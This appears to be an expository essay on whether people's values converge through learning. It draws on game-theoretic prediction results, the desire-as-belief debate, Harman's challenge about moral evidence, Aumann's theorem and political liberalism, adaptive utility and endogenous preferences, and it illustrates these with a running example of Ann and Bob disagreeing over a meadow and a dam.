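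The general theorem also covers players who care about the future. It starts from a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and requires every equilibrium of that game to give each action a positive probability. A small random amount is added to each payoff and stays fixed, and only the player who receives that payoff knows the amount. If these amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that some player never learns to predict the other, in the sense that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not go to zero. This is true for any way of learning from past play.

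The proof assumes, for contradiction, that both players forecast well. Their payoffs sum to almost zero, and either can secure about zero by tossing a coin, so neither can expect to gain much. But a player whose next move was predictable would let the other gain. Both must therefore randomize for many rounds in a row. A player randomizes only when indifferent between moves, and almost no payoffs keep a player indifferent for that long.

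Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply here because absolute continuity fails. Suppose Ann and Bob each think the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each then predicts that the other will randomize, but both actually choose heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Neither player's prior allows for the other's strategy. Foster and Young cite John Nachbar's argument that it is hard to find any plausible family of priors that avoids this problem in such games.

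The theorem depends on the players' interests being nearly opposed, so that each has a reason to exploit a correct prediction. Players who gain by coordinating usually want to be predictable. Foster and Young extend the result to every finite game if the random amounts are normally distributed, but prediction then fails with only some positive probability, which could be tiny. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that two spectators with compatible priors will come to agree in their forecasts of the game, whatever happens to the players' forecasts.

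### Public evidence that nobody controls

A defender of the belief theorems can reply that people should rely on public evidence that none of them controls. If a gauge in the river displayed the measurement to everyone, Bob would not need to ask Ann. A noise meter at the café door would settle whether it was lively, regardless of the customers' tastes. This reply is harder to apply to matching pennies, because each player wants to know what the other is about to choose, and no instrument can measure that. Still, Ann and Bob could agree completely about rainfall even if they never learned to predict each other at pennies.

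This reply seems right for questions that such instruments can answer. It does not cover the parents' problem, since the number of sick children is public but depends on choices other parents made in private. Someone also has to pay for the gauge and decide where to put it, and people with different values may want to measure different things.

Weaker safeguards can work where no neutral instrument exists. One is to make claims checkable, so that an adviser can withhold evidence but not falsify it. *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (1997) restates the known result that an adviser who always wants the receiver to do more will then reveal everything. If Ann wanted the highest possible dam, she would show Bob the largest possible measurement if she had it. Bob would therefore take silence to mean a smaller measurement, so she would also show the next largest if she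 had that, and so on down the scale until silence could mean only the smallest. Most real advice is probably not fully checkable but carries some penalty for lying, so it should convey more than cheap talk but less than fully checkable claims would.

Bob could also consult a second surveyor. Wolitzky shows that two informed advisers may both report the truth if the receiver responds to any conflict between their reports with an action both advisers dislike, because neither can then gain by lying alone. This requires that such an action exists and that Bob has beliefs that would justify taking it.

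If there were a public gauge, Ann and Bob would agree about the river, but she would still want the dam a metre higher than he does.

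## Treating values as beliefs about what is good

Some philosophers hold that the difference that remains when Ann and Bob agree about the river is also a difference in belief, about how good the outcomes really are. If they are right, the theorems about belief apply directly to values.

### Utility as an estimate of objective utility

Suppose that every outcome has an objective utility, which is how good it really is, whoever judges. Nobody knows these numbers for certain, but people can have credences about them. Pettigrew examines the view that a person's utility for an outcome is her expectation of its objective utility, and credits the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood with defending something like it. If OU₁, OU₂ and so on are the functions that might, as far as she knows, give the objective utilities, then for any outcome x:

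U(x) = sum over i of P(OUᵢ is the true function) × OUᵢ(x)

Bob and Ann disagree about how likely it is that the meadow has value apart from anyone's enjoyment of it. Leaving that enjoyment aside, suppose the meadow's survival is worth 10 if it has such value and 0 if it doesn't. Bob's credence that it does is 0.8 and Ann's is 0.2, so the expected value of its survival is 8 for Bob and 2 for Ann.

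On this view, a change in values is a change of opinion. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who longed for years to play in a band and now wants only to study particle physics. She has become less confident that a musician's life is objectively good and more confident that a physicist's is. New parents who say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family may mean that they literally learned it.

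It follows that if two people's credences about objective utility converge, their utilities converge too. Let d be the total variation distance between their credences about which function is the true one, and let R be the gap between the highest and lowest values that any of the functions gives to any outcome. Then for every outcome x:

|U(x) for Ann − U(x) for Bob| ≤ R × d

The reasoning is the same as for two sisters who share a utility function but have different forecasts. Here R is 10 and d is 0.6, so the largest possible gap is 6, which is also the actual gap. The converse does not hold, because someone who is certain that the meadow is worth 5 assigns it the same utility as someone who thinks 0 and 10 are equally likely.

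Pettigrew adds that all the candidate functions must measure value on the same scale, and it is hard to see what would determine that scale. Suppose one theory counts only people's interests and ranks the bypass above the meadow by 6, while another also counts nature and ranks the meadow higher. Neither theory determines how large the second difference is in the first theory's units. If Ann puts it at 6 and Bob at 12, and both have a credence of 0.6 in the first theory, Ann favours the bypass by 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2, while Bob favours the meadow by 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 6 = 1.2. A believer in objective utility can reply that at least one of them has the scale wrong, but then people need evidence about the scale as well as about the theories.

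Even with a common scale, values will converge in this way only if a rational person's desires can be estimates of goodness, if there is evidence about goodness, if people's priors let them learn from it, and if people want what they believe to be good.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis attacked a simpler version of the view in *Desire as belief* (1988) and again in a sequel of 1996. According to the simpler version, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes that it would be good. If A is the proposition that the meadow survives, G is the proposition that its survival would be good, and desires run from 0 to 1, then:

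desire for A = P(G)

Lewis also assumed Invariance, the condition that learning that A is true does not change how much a person desires A. Suppose both conditions hold before and after she learns that the meadow will survive. Her desire for A is P(G) before and P(G given A) afterwards, and by Invariance these are equal. So her credence that the meadow's survival would be good must be independent of whether it survives.

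This independence is fragile. Suppose she starts by giving equal credence to four possibilities:

| | Survival would be good | Survival would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow survives | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Meadow is lost | 1/4 | 1/4 |

At this point P(G) and P(G given A) are both 1/2. A reliable friend then tells her that the meadow will survive or its survival would be good, or both. This rules out the bottom right-hand cell and raises the other three to 1/3. P(G) is now 2/3, but P(G given A) is still 1/2. She has only conditionalized, but the two numbers, which had to be equal, now differ. Lewis concluded that desires are not beliefs about the good. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that requiring only approximate equality does not help, because some evidence makes the numbers differ greatly.

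Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reply that Invariance is the faulty assumption. Lewis was using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true. If a world with the meadow is worth 10 more than a world without it, and a person's credence that it will survive is p, the news of its survival is worth 10 × (1 − p) to her. That is 5 when her credence is 0.5, 1 when it is 0.9, and 0 when she is certain, because the meadow's survival is then no longer news. Stefánsson and Bradley find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not already have.

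Lewis argued separately that believers in objective value must accept Invariance. He reasoned that a complete description of a possible world would include what is good in that world, so a person could value the world by following the description, whatever her own opinions about goodness. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that such a description would have to include claims about its own goodness, and that a believer in objective value need not accept that such descriptions exist.

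They also reject the simple view because it treats goodness as all or nothing, when goodness comes in degrees. Suppose two of your friends are drowning. You are almost certain that it would be good to save each of them, and you think that saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. If desire equalled credence, your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be nearly 2, but credence cannot exceed 1. With six friends in the water, your credence that it would be good to save any particular one could be no higher than about 1/6.

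Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a version with degrees:

desire for A = sum over i of i × P(the world is good to degree i, given A)

This has the same form as the view Pettigrew discusses, and Broome points out that it is consistent with decision theory. It also explains what went wrong in the table. The friend's news changed the credence that the meadow's survival would be good, but Broome's formula uses that credence conditional on the meadow surviving, which the news did not change.

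Broome's formula still faces a difficulty when a person learns A. Her credences given A stay the same, so the right-hand side does too, but the left-hand side, measured as the value of news, falls to zero. Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that "good to degree i" must be indexical, like "here" or "now", because what it picks out depends on the person's current attitudes. Hájek and Pettit had earlier shown that treating goodness as indexical also avoids Lewis's argument. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because it does not ensure that the beliefs are about objective goodness.

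If goodness depended on each person's attitudes in every respect, Ann and Bob could both be right about the meadow, with no common answer to converge on. But Jeffrey's theory seems to require a much milder dependence. It measures value from a moving zero, set by how good the person currently expects the world to be. Two climbers who measure a summit's height from where they stand get different numbers, which change as they climb, but they can still agree on its height above sea level. The conflict does not arise if utility has a fixed zero.

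So decision theory allows desires to be estimates of goodness, but it doesn't settle whether everyone is estimating the same thing. Broome recommends the formula both to followers of David Hume, who held that no belief by itself rationally requires a desire, and to Hume's opponents. Stefánsson and Bradley quote Broome as saying that a Humean thinks people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Ann could accept the formula and take "good" to mean what satisfies her own desires. Convergence requires the further claim that there is one objective utility function for everyone.

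### Whether anything counts as evidence about value

In *Ethics and observation* (1977), Harman grants that people can test moral principles against their judgements about cases. One such principle is that one should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than the reverse. It agrees with people's judgements when a doctor can save either five accident victims or one who is worse off, but conflicts with them when the doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for organs. Harman doubts that such judgements are evidence of anything beyond the person who makes them.

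Harman compares two observers. A physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat, and thinks at once that this is wrong. To explain the physicist's thought, we can reasonably assume that a proton passed through the chamber and caused the trail. To explain the onlooker's thought, we need to assume only that the children burned the cat and that she has a certain moral sensibility, perhaps from her upbringing; whether the act really was wrong seems irrelevant.

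We can express this challenge as a likelihood ratio:

P(she judges it wrong, given that it is wrong) / P(she judges it wrong, given that it is not)

If her upbringing would have led her to the same judgement either way, the ratio is 1 and the judgement is no evidence of wrongness. Harman considers whether ethics might resemble mathematics, since numbers can't be observed either. But mathematics has indirect support because scientists use it to explain what they observe, and they never seem to need a purely moral assumption for that purpose.

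Suppose Bob's odds that the meadow has value of its own are 4:1 and Ann's are 1:4, and they share a series of observations that are independent given the truth. Each observation multiplies both people's odds by the likelihood ratio. If that ratio is 1, their odds never change, but if it is even slightly above 1, and the same each time, enough observations will bring both of them close to certainty that the meadow has value of its own.

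| Observations | Bob's and Ann's odds if the ratio is 1 | Bob's and Ann's odds if the ratio is 2 | Their utilities for the meadow if the ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4:1 and 1:4 | 4:1 and 1:4 | 8.00 and 2.00 |
| 2 | 4:1 and 1:4 | 16:1 and 1:1 | 9.41 and 5.00 |
| 5 | 4:1 and 1:4 | 128:1 and 8:1 | 9.92 and 8.89 |
| 10 | 4:1 and 1:4 | 4096:1 and 256:1 | 10.00 and 9.96 |

At a ratio of 1, no number of observations would bring them closer. At a ratio of 2, ten observations are enough to make their values for the meadow almost equal, and at a ratio of 1.1, 73 would have the same effect. A believer in objective value therefore needs to claim only that moral judgement is slightly more likely to favour a view if that view is true, not that it is very reliable. The judgements must also be independent, which may be the harder requirement to meet. If ten villagers learned to love meadows from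 the same schoolteacher, their ten judgements may carry little more weight than one.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman in *Moral explanations* (1985). His test, as quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, is to ask what would have happened if the moral assumption had been false. If the assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, that fact should have occurred anyway. But Sturgeon argues that if Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of millions of people, so his depravity helps to explain the order. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) applies the test to the cat example. If what the children did had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitous cruelty, and the onlooker would not have judged it wrong.

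This reply seems to work for disputes about particular acts between people who share moral principles. Given that gratuitous cruelty is wrong, the children's act would have had to differ in some observable way for it not to be wrong. For example, they might have been burning a toy. The onlooker would then have been less likely to condemn them, so the likelihood ratio is above 1.

But it does not help people who disagree about the principles themselves. To compare the hypothesis that gratuitous cruelty is wrong with the hypothesis that it is not, we have to hold the other facts fixed. On either hypothesis, the same children burn the same cat, and an onlooker with the same upbringing makes the same judgement. Ann and Bob have this kind of dispute, because they can agree about every plant and insect in the meadow and still disagree about whether the meadow's survival matters for its own sake.

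To get a ratio above 1 here, a believer in objective value needs moral truths to influence moral judgements, or at least to be correlated with them. Harman's solution was to identify moral properties with natural ones, which can affect what people observe. If goodness is a natural property, studying that property is a way to study goodness. But people who disagree about what is good will often disagree about which natural property it is, and it is unclear what observation would settle that.

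### The Independence Principle

Pettigrew states an assumption that makes the problem sharper. According to the Independence Principle, a person's credence about the state of the world should not depend on which function gives the objective utilities. On the supposition that she performs a given act, for any state s:

P(s given that OUᵢ is the true function) = P(s)

Pettigrew uses this assumption, with a principle about trusting one's later credences, to prove that a person should value each option now exactly as she expects to value it later. The assumption looks harmless for ordinary decisions. For example, whether the bypass would reduce accidents does not seem to depend on what the meadow is worth.

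But independence works in both directions. By Bayes' rule:

P(OUᵢ is the true function, given s) = P(s given that OUᵢ is the true function) × P(OUᵢ is the true function) / P(s)

By the Independence Principle, the first term on the right equals P(s), so the two cancel, and learning s does not change the credence that OUᵢ is the true function. If s can be any fact about the world, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and nobody can learn anything about value by observing the world, including what people conclude after years of careful thought or how a parent feels on first holding a child. Ann and Bob would keep their utilities of 2 and 8 whatever they observed.

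Someone who believes that values converge therefore has to restrict the principle. She could accept it for facts such as accident counts and river levels but reject it for others, such as the considered judgements of people with very different upbringings. She would then have to calculate an outcome's utility from the credences about value she would have if that outcome occurred, as Broome's formula already allows. This is a reasonable position, but it assumes that moral judgements carry some information about value, which Harman denies.

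### Priors about value

Even if there is evidence about value, people can learn from it only if their priors allow them to. If Ann gives probability zero to the claim that the meadow has value of its own, no evidence will change this. Some people seem to be certain of their basic values, perhaps for religious reasons, and they might regard any doubt as a failing.

Nihilists, as Harman uses the term, think that there are no moral facts at all. A moderate version treats moral judgements as expressions of feeling, like saying "Alas!", so credences about value have nothing to be about. A strong suspicion that nihilism is true need not prevent agreement. Suppose that Ann gives it a credence of 0.9, and that we count every outcome as worth 0 if it is true. All her utilities are then a tenth of what they would have been, which is only a change of unit, so her other credences about value determine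 her preferences exactly as before. But if she is certain of nihilism, every outcome is worth 0 to her, so the formula gives her no preferences.

People must also interpret the evidence in similar ways. *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?* (Bosworth and Taylor, 2020) discusses Jonathan Quong's claim that a Catholic and an atheist who disagree about whether faith is good have no evidence that both would accept. Suppose that Bob thinks each of ten observations is twice as likely if the meadow has value of its own, and Ann thinks each is half as likely. Bob's odds would rise from 4:1 to 4096:1, while Ann's would fall from 1:4 to 1:4096. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not rule this out, because perhaps no series of observations would reveal the meadow's value.

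### Whether people want what they believe to be good

Even if these problems are solved and Ann, like Bob, becomes almost certain that the meadow has value of its own, she might not care about it. Lewis held that "we are moved entirely by desire" and that beliefs only guide people towards what they already want. Similarly, *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) argues that nobody acts without a desire. If that is right, a new belief about the good will change what Ann does only when it is connected to some desire, such as a desire to do what is good.

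Stefánsson and Bradley argue that this does not refute the link between desire and belief, because the link is a claim about what rationality requires. They cite the philosopher Michael Smith, who defends Hume's theory of motivation but allows that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. Someone who believes it would be good to help an old woman across the street, but doesn't want to, would then be irrational in the same way as someone with inconsistent credences. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that ordinary people often fail to want what they think is good.

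We could make the link between utility and belief about the good true by definition, by using "utility" to mean a person's estimate of objective utility. If people's credences about value converged, their utilities would then have to converge too, but these utilities might no longer predict how anyone votes. If we instead use "utility" for whatever explains people's choices, the link becomes a substantive claim that is probably only partly true for many people.

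Parents are a difficult case for the formula. A mother may believe that a stranger's child matters just as much as her own, yet care far more about her own, without seeming irrational. A defender of the formula could say that it is objectively good for parents to favour their own children. But two mothers who both believe this may still want different outcomes when they have to decide whose child gets the last place at a school. To explain why each is right to want the place for her own child, the defender would have to let the goodness of an outcome depend on whose point of view we take.

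### Aumann's theorem and moral disagreement

To apply Aumann's theorem to values, suppose Ann and Bob shared a prior that gave even odds on whether the meadow has value of its own. Separate experiences then moved Bob's odds to 4:1 and Ann's to 1:4. If their experiences are independent given the truth, and they learn each other's odds, they should combine the two pieces of evidence. The likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel, so each ends with a credence of 0.5 and a utility of 5 for the meadow.

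This example assumes that experiences can be evidence about value. If Harman is right that they cannot, Ann and Bob could never have moved away from their common prior, so they would have agreed all along. Moral disagreement between rational people would then have to come from different priors or from attitudes that are not beliefs.

Bosworth and Taylor use the theorem to question political liberalism, John Rawls's view that reasonable people can disagree about what makes a life good and still agree on fair rules for living together. They argue that if people are rational enough to reach agreement about the rules, Aumann's theorem implies that they should also be able to agree about the good. To avoid this, a liberal has to find a condition of the theorem that holds for debates about justice but fails for debates about the good. Bosworth and Taylor consider five conditions:

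- People have a common prior.
- Communicating and updating cost nothing.
- People state their opinions sincerely and clearly.
- The opinions are about something that can be true or false.
- The opinions are not indexical.

Bosworth and Taylor think the first four do not help liberals. On common priors, they follow Robin Hanson, who imagines people learning that an experiment on their brains convinced them that fleas sing. It would be irrational for them to keep believing it. Bosworth and Taylor argue that people who got their moral starting points from their culture should likewise not favour those starting points just because they are their own. They should give more weight to views that developed in conditions favourable to finding the truth, such as free and open discussion. This advice would be easier to follow in physics than in ethics. Someone who thinks that people learn what is good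 through revelation will disagree about which conditions are favourable, so the original disagreement will reappear as a disagreement about those conditions.

A utilitarian only needs to report her credence to a religious fundamentalist, not explain her whole philosophy, and Aaronson's results suggest that a modest number of such messages would be enough for agreement. Insincerity and ambiguity seem, if anything, worse in politics. Bosworth and Taylor recall that in the Northern Ireland peace talks, unionists accepted Sinn Féin's eligibility for parliament on condition that it "gave up violence", wrongly thinking this meant it had agreed to decommission its weapons. Finally, people who call something good usually think they are stating a truth, and even a liberal who wants only a workable settlement needs people to agree on its terms.

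That leaves indexicality. If someone tells you, "I am living in the United Kingdom," you learn where they live, but it would be absurd to take this as evidence that you live there too. Bosworth and Taylor suggest that claims about what is good work the same way. If so, when Bob says that the meadow is good, Ann learns something about Bob but has no reason to change her own view.

Aumann's proof that Ann's and Bob's credences are equal requires both to be credences in the same event. If "good" is indexical, Ann's credence is about whether the meadow is good by her standards, and Bob's is about whether it is good by his. The proof therefore doesn't show that these credences are equal, even if Ann and Bob share a prior and are perfectly rational and honest.

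Bosworth and Taylor support their suggestion by pointing out that justifications of value eventually run out. Recessions are bad because they cause unemployment, unemployment is bad because it makes people less satisfied with their lives, and life satisfaction just is good. They compare this with a person's knowledge of who she is. In a story by the philosopher John Perry, a shopper follows a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag, and then realises that he is that person. If we kept asking how he knows this, he could eventually say only that he just knows.

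The comparison is weak, because justifications in arithmetic also run out, and nobody concludes that 5 + 7 = 12 is a claim about the speaker. An indexical reading is also awkward because it implies that if Bob says the meadow is good and Ann says it is not, both could be speaking the truth, even though they seem to contradict each other. They could agree completely that the meadow's survival is worth 8 by Bob's standards and 2 by Ann's, without either having a reason to change what they want.

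## Learning one's own tastes from experience

People can be unsure what something is worth even by their own standards. Ann has never swum in the river, so she doesn't know how much she would enjoy it. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, point out that standard decision theory lets people revise their probabilities when they get new information, but makes no provision for revising their utilities. They had proposed a remedy in 1975.

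### Adaptive utility

Cyert and DeGroot suppose that a person's utility function contains a parameter, θ, whose value she does not know. She has a prior over θ and conditionalizes as experience shows her how much she likes things. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, calls θ her state of mind and works out the foundations of the theory. Her adaptive utility for an outcome x is the average of the utilities it might have for her:

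adaptive utility of x = sum over θ of P(θ) × U(x given θ)

This has the same form as an expectation of objective utility, but the unknown is a fact about the person. It raises the same problem of scale, because tripling the utilities for one state of mind would leave her preferences in that state unchanged but could change which option has the highest average utility.

Houlding's solution is to ask someone unsure of her tastes to compare outcomes paired with states of mind. For example, a patient may turn out to care only about a quick recovery, or equally about recovery and side effects. She might judge the best result in the second state of mind to be as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best result in the first, and the worst result otherwise. Houlding shows that someone who can make such comparisons, and who accepts the usual axioms for them, should maximize expected adaptive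 utility. The comparisons are hard to make because people can't choose their tastes, so nobody can actually take the gamble.

Houlding's main example is a woman who buys either an apple or a banana for each of n lunches. She knows that an apple gives her a utility of 1. She has never tasted a banana, which would give her a utility of either 0 or 2, and she would learn which from one taste. If her credence that it is 0 is 0.8, a banana has an expected utility of 0.4, so for a single lunch she should buy the apple.

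Over five lunches, buying only apples would give her a total of 5. If she tries a banana first, there is a 0.8 chance that she dislikes it and gets 0 that day and 4 from apples afterwards, and a 0.2 chance that she likes it and gets 10 from five bananas. Her expected total is 5.2, so she should try the banana. Over n lunches, trying it first is worthwhile if her credence that she would dislike it is below n/(n + 1).

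The prospect of learning matters here because the shopper learns only if she buys the banana. Cyert and DeGroot thought that this prospect should affect her choice even if she would get the same information whatever she did. Houlding rejects this, comparing it to expecting one's posterior to differ from one's prior. The shopper's estimate of her own taste is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its current value. So if she will get a free sample tomorrow anyway, she should choose today's lunch by today's estimate.

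In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) describe trying a good as an investment in information, and expect that consumers will usually learn their utility functions quite precisely. *Preference Discovery* (2018), however, concludes that if people can learn their tastes only through experience, they will never learn some of them, because trying a new thing means giving up something else. Learning is less likely for people who are impatient or poor, and for goods that are rare or expensive.

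Two people with the same tastes may therefore never arrive at the same estimates. Suppose two women each have a credence of 0.8 that they would dislike bananas, but both would in fact love them. One is buying five lunches and the other three. The first will try a banana and value bananas at 2 from then on, while the second will keep to apples and go on valuing bananas at 0.4.

### Separate evidence about separate tastes

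One banana may be underripe, and one swim may fall on a cold day, so a single experience usually gives only a noisy indication of a person's taste. Suppose that Ann and Bob both take up river swimming. Each starts with an expected value of 0 for it, on a scale that we'll assume they share. Each is as uncertain about their own taste as about how far any one swim will reflect it, so the prior variance equals the variance of the noise. If both are normally distributed, the prior counts for as much as one swim:

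estimate after n swims = n/(n + 1) × average enjoyment so far

Suppose for simplicity that Ann's swims average 7 and Bob's average 3 from the first swim onwards. After one swim their estimates are 3.5 and 1.5. After nine they are 6.3 and 2.7. The gap between their estimates starts at 0 and tends to 4 as they keep swimming.

Ann and Bob began in complete agreement, and conditionalizing made their estimates diverge. They could have predicted this, but not which of them would turn out to be keener on swimming. If their tastes are independent and the prior variance is σ², the expected squared gap between their estimates after n swims is 2σ² × n/(n + 1), which rises from 0 towards 2σ².

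The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still applies to their beliefs. If they tell each other honestly how every swim felt, they share all the evidence, and they will come to agree that swimming is worth 7 to Ann and 3 to Bob. But these are facts about two different people, so accepting both gives Bob no reason to swim more often. Each person's values converge on a correct answer about that person without approaching the other's values.

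Nobody else can check a person's report of how much she enjoyed something. Cooke notes in *Preference discovery and experimentation* (2017) that economists usually identify a person's credences from bets on observable events, and that this method fails for tastes. A bookmaker who took bets on how much Ann enjoyed her swim would have to rely on her word to settle them.

We can describe all this without saying that anyone's basic values changed. If Ann wants enjoyment for its own sake, swimming is a means to it, and she has only learned how well that means works. The model fits this description, since the function U(x given θ) stays fixed and only her credences about θ change. Ann and Bob might then have the same basic value, enjoyment, and still want different things, because each wants their own enjoyment.

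### A shared part and a personal part

Tastes are probably not independent. Cooke describes a commuter, Alice, who can learn whether she would like Uber by riding with its competitor Lyft, because she expects to feel much the same about both. People can learn from one another in a similar way if their tastes have something in common. Suppose that each person's taste for swimming is the sum of two parts:

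Ann's taste = shared human part + Ann's personal part

Bob's taste = shared human part + Bob's personal part

Let every part have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the noise in each swim have a variance of 2, so that one swim still counts for as much as the prior. If Ann swims once and reports a 7, Bob should raise his estimate of his own taste from 0 to 1.75 before he swims. The table compares the results when they keep their experiences to themselves and when they pool them.

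| Swims each | Ann and Bob, without pooling | Gap | Estimate of the shared part, with pooling | Ann and Bob, with pooling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 and 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.67 and 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 6.3 and 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.10 | 6.29 and 3.02 | 3.27 |
| Unlimited | 7 and 3 | 4.0 | 3.33 | 7 and 3 | 4.0 |

Pooling keeps the estimates closer together at first, because each person treats the other's enjoyment as evidence about how people generally respond to cold water. The effect fades as they learn more about themselves.

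To learn the shared part, Ann and Bob need to know more people's tastes rather than swim more themselves. Suppose Ann expected it to be 0 and Bob expected 10, and 99 villagers, including the two of them, swim often enough to know their own tastes, which average 5. Ann then estimates the shared part to be 4.95, and Bob estimates it to be 5.05. Their estimates were 10 apart and are now 0.1 apart, but their own tastes still differ by 4.

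Therefore, the less the personal parts vary between people, the closer learning can bring their values. If everyone shares one deep set of preferences, as some have claimed, the personal parts are all zero and learning would bring everyone to the same values. We can't determine from the mathematics of updating whether everyone does share such a set.

### A "Bayes' theorem" for utility

Another proposal applies something like Bayes' rule to utilities directly. Tesfatsion (1976), in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, considers a trader who sells a perishable good and has to decide each period how much to order. Working out new probabilities for demand may be too difficult, so Tesfatsion suggests a shortcut. After each period, the trader takes every possible order size and adds the utility it would have brought, given what customers turned out to want:

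new U(order) = old U(order) + u(what happened, given that order)

If V is the exponential of U, and v the exponential of u, the addition becomes a multiplication:

new V(order) is proportional to old V(order) × v(what happened, given that order)

This rule has the same form as Bayes' rule, with V in place of the credence in a hypothesis and v in place of the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Tesfatsion proves that if utility falls with the square of the distance between the order and demand, the starting function's influence on the trader's choice fades away in the long run, much as a prior's does.

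This result describes people's beliefs converging, even when their values stay different. Suppose Ann and Bob run bread stalls with the same daily demand. Ann wants her order to match demand exactly, while Bob wants ten loaves left over so that nobody goes home without bread. At first Ann expects to sell 20 loaves and Bob expects to sell 80, so she orders 20 and he orders 90. If demand averages 50 over the first nine days, the rule takes their orders to 47 and 63. If demand keeps averaging 50, their orders will approach 50 and 60, which still differ by the ten loaves Bob wants left over.

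The rule has removed the part of the gap that came from different expectations about demand, so the remaining ten loaves reflect different values. The likelihoods in Bayes' rule are forecasts, so credence shifts away from hypotheses that predict badly and towards their rivals. In Tesfatsion's rule, the trader supplies her own utilities in place of likelihoods, so no number of customers can be evidence against Bob's wish for spare loaves. The rule even lets the trader supply different utilities every period without explaining why they changed. Tesfatsion notes that no general argument from coherence requires utilities to add up as probabilities must.

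### Whether experience reveals tastes or makes them

Adaptive utility assumes that Ann's taste for swimming existed before she entered the water. Cyert and DeGroot suggested that fashions come and go because consumers revise their beliefs about what they like, and that the theory could also explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between lotteries that fits no fixed utility function. Houlding accepts the theory but doubts both explanations. Being offered two lotteries does not seem to teach people about their tastes, and fashions more probably change because tastes themselves change.

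It is hard to tell from people's choices whether they are learning their tastes or their tastes are changing. In Cooke's example, Alice takes the bus to work on what she thinks is her last day of commuting. When she hears that she will be commuting for a few more weeks, she tries Uber on the way home. She switches only because it is now more useful to know whether she likes Uber, although she seems to have changed her mind about which she prefers. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, compares people who are learning about a fixed taste with people whose taste evolves, and finds that choices made in a single period cannot distinguish them. A student who switches from wanting a job in finance to wanting one in government might be doing either. Duraj shows how an observer who assumes that the student is learning could use choices over several years to work out when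 the learning stops.

The martingale property gives a partial test of whether experience reveals a taste or changes it. Suppose Ann knows that nearly everyone who swims for a year comes to love it. If swimming would reveal a love she already has, she should raise her estimate of its value to her now. If she instead says that swimming is worth nothing to her today and will be worth 7 in a year, she is predicting a change in her taste, as Aneri did when she considered joining the police. The absence of such a prediction doesn't show that her taste will stay the same, because tastes might also change in ways that nobody can foresee.

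If experience does make tastes, even one person's values need not settle. *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* (Day, 1986) gives a simple model in which the share of income that someone wants to spend on a good is proportional to how much of it she consumed last time, up to a limit of 1. The share grows if her income is above a critical level and shrinks if it is below. Suppose that Ann and Bob both follow this rule and start by wanting to spend half their income on concerts, but her income is 10% above the critical level and his is 10% below it. After eight rounds, Ann wants to spend all her income on concerts, while Bob wants to spend 22% of his, and his share is still falling.

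In another of Day's models, consuming a lot of something puts a person off it:

new share = k × old share × (1 − old share)

Here k increases with income. When k is low, the share settles, but when k is between about 3.57 and 4, the share can cycle or move erratically forever. With k at 3.9, two people who start with shares of 0.300 and 0.301 will have shares of 0.58 and 0.36 after eleven rounds. Day suggests that alcoholic binges might work this way. These models show that such behavior is possible, but Day does not measure how often tastes behave like this. Variety in what people consume is only weak evidence that they do, since someone with fixed tastes can also tire of a dish for a while.

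Experience probably both reveals tastes and creates them. Eating a banana for the first time seems mainly to reveal a taste, whereas twenty years in the police could plausibly create some. This matters for convergence because learning about fixed tastes can never bring those tastes closer together. If experience creates tastes, Ann and Bob might become more alike by having the same experiences.

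## Shared influences on values and what has been measured

Suppose Ann and Bob both spend a year as wardens of the meadow, and by the end they value it equally. They may have learned something that gave each of them a reason to value it as they do, or they may simply have picked up the attitude of the meadow lovers around them.

Evidence gives a person a reason to change her mind, whereas an influence changes what she wants without giving her one. Forethought describes a case that looks mostly like influence. Polygamy was once a defining practice of the Mormon Church, and the US government put intense pressure on the church to end it. In 1890 the church's president reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The pressure would presumably have worked equally well whether or not polygamy was wrong, so it was not evidence either way.

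Evidence and influence are often hard to separate. A school passes on facts and arguments along with its teachers' tastes, and former pupils may not know which of these changed their minds. If Harman is right that there can be no evidence about basic values, every change in them comes from influence.

Shared influences can make people's values more alike, even without a theorem that rational people must agree. But they can also leave people as far apart as before, or push them further apart. Suppose the meadow's survival is again worth 2 to Ann and 8 to Bob, and a local newspaper campaigns for the meadow for ten years. Each year, the campaign might close a tenth of the remaining gap between each reader's valuation and the newspaper's own valuation of 9. Alternatively, it might raise each reader's valuation by 0.1 a year, or by 2% a year.

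| Effect of the newspaper | Ann after ten years | Bob after ten years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| Draws readers towards 9 | 6.56 | 8.65 | 2.09 |
| Adds 0.1 a year | 3.00 | 9.00 | 6.00 |
| Adds 2% a year | 2.44 | 9.75 | 7.31 |

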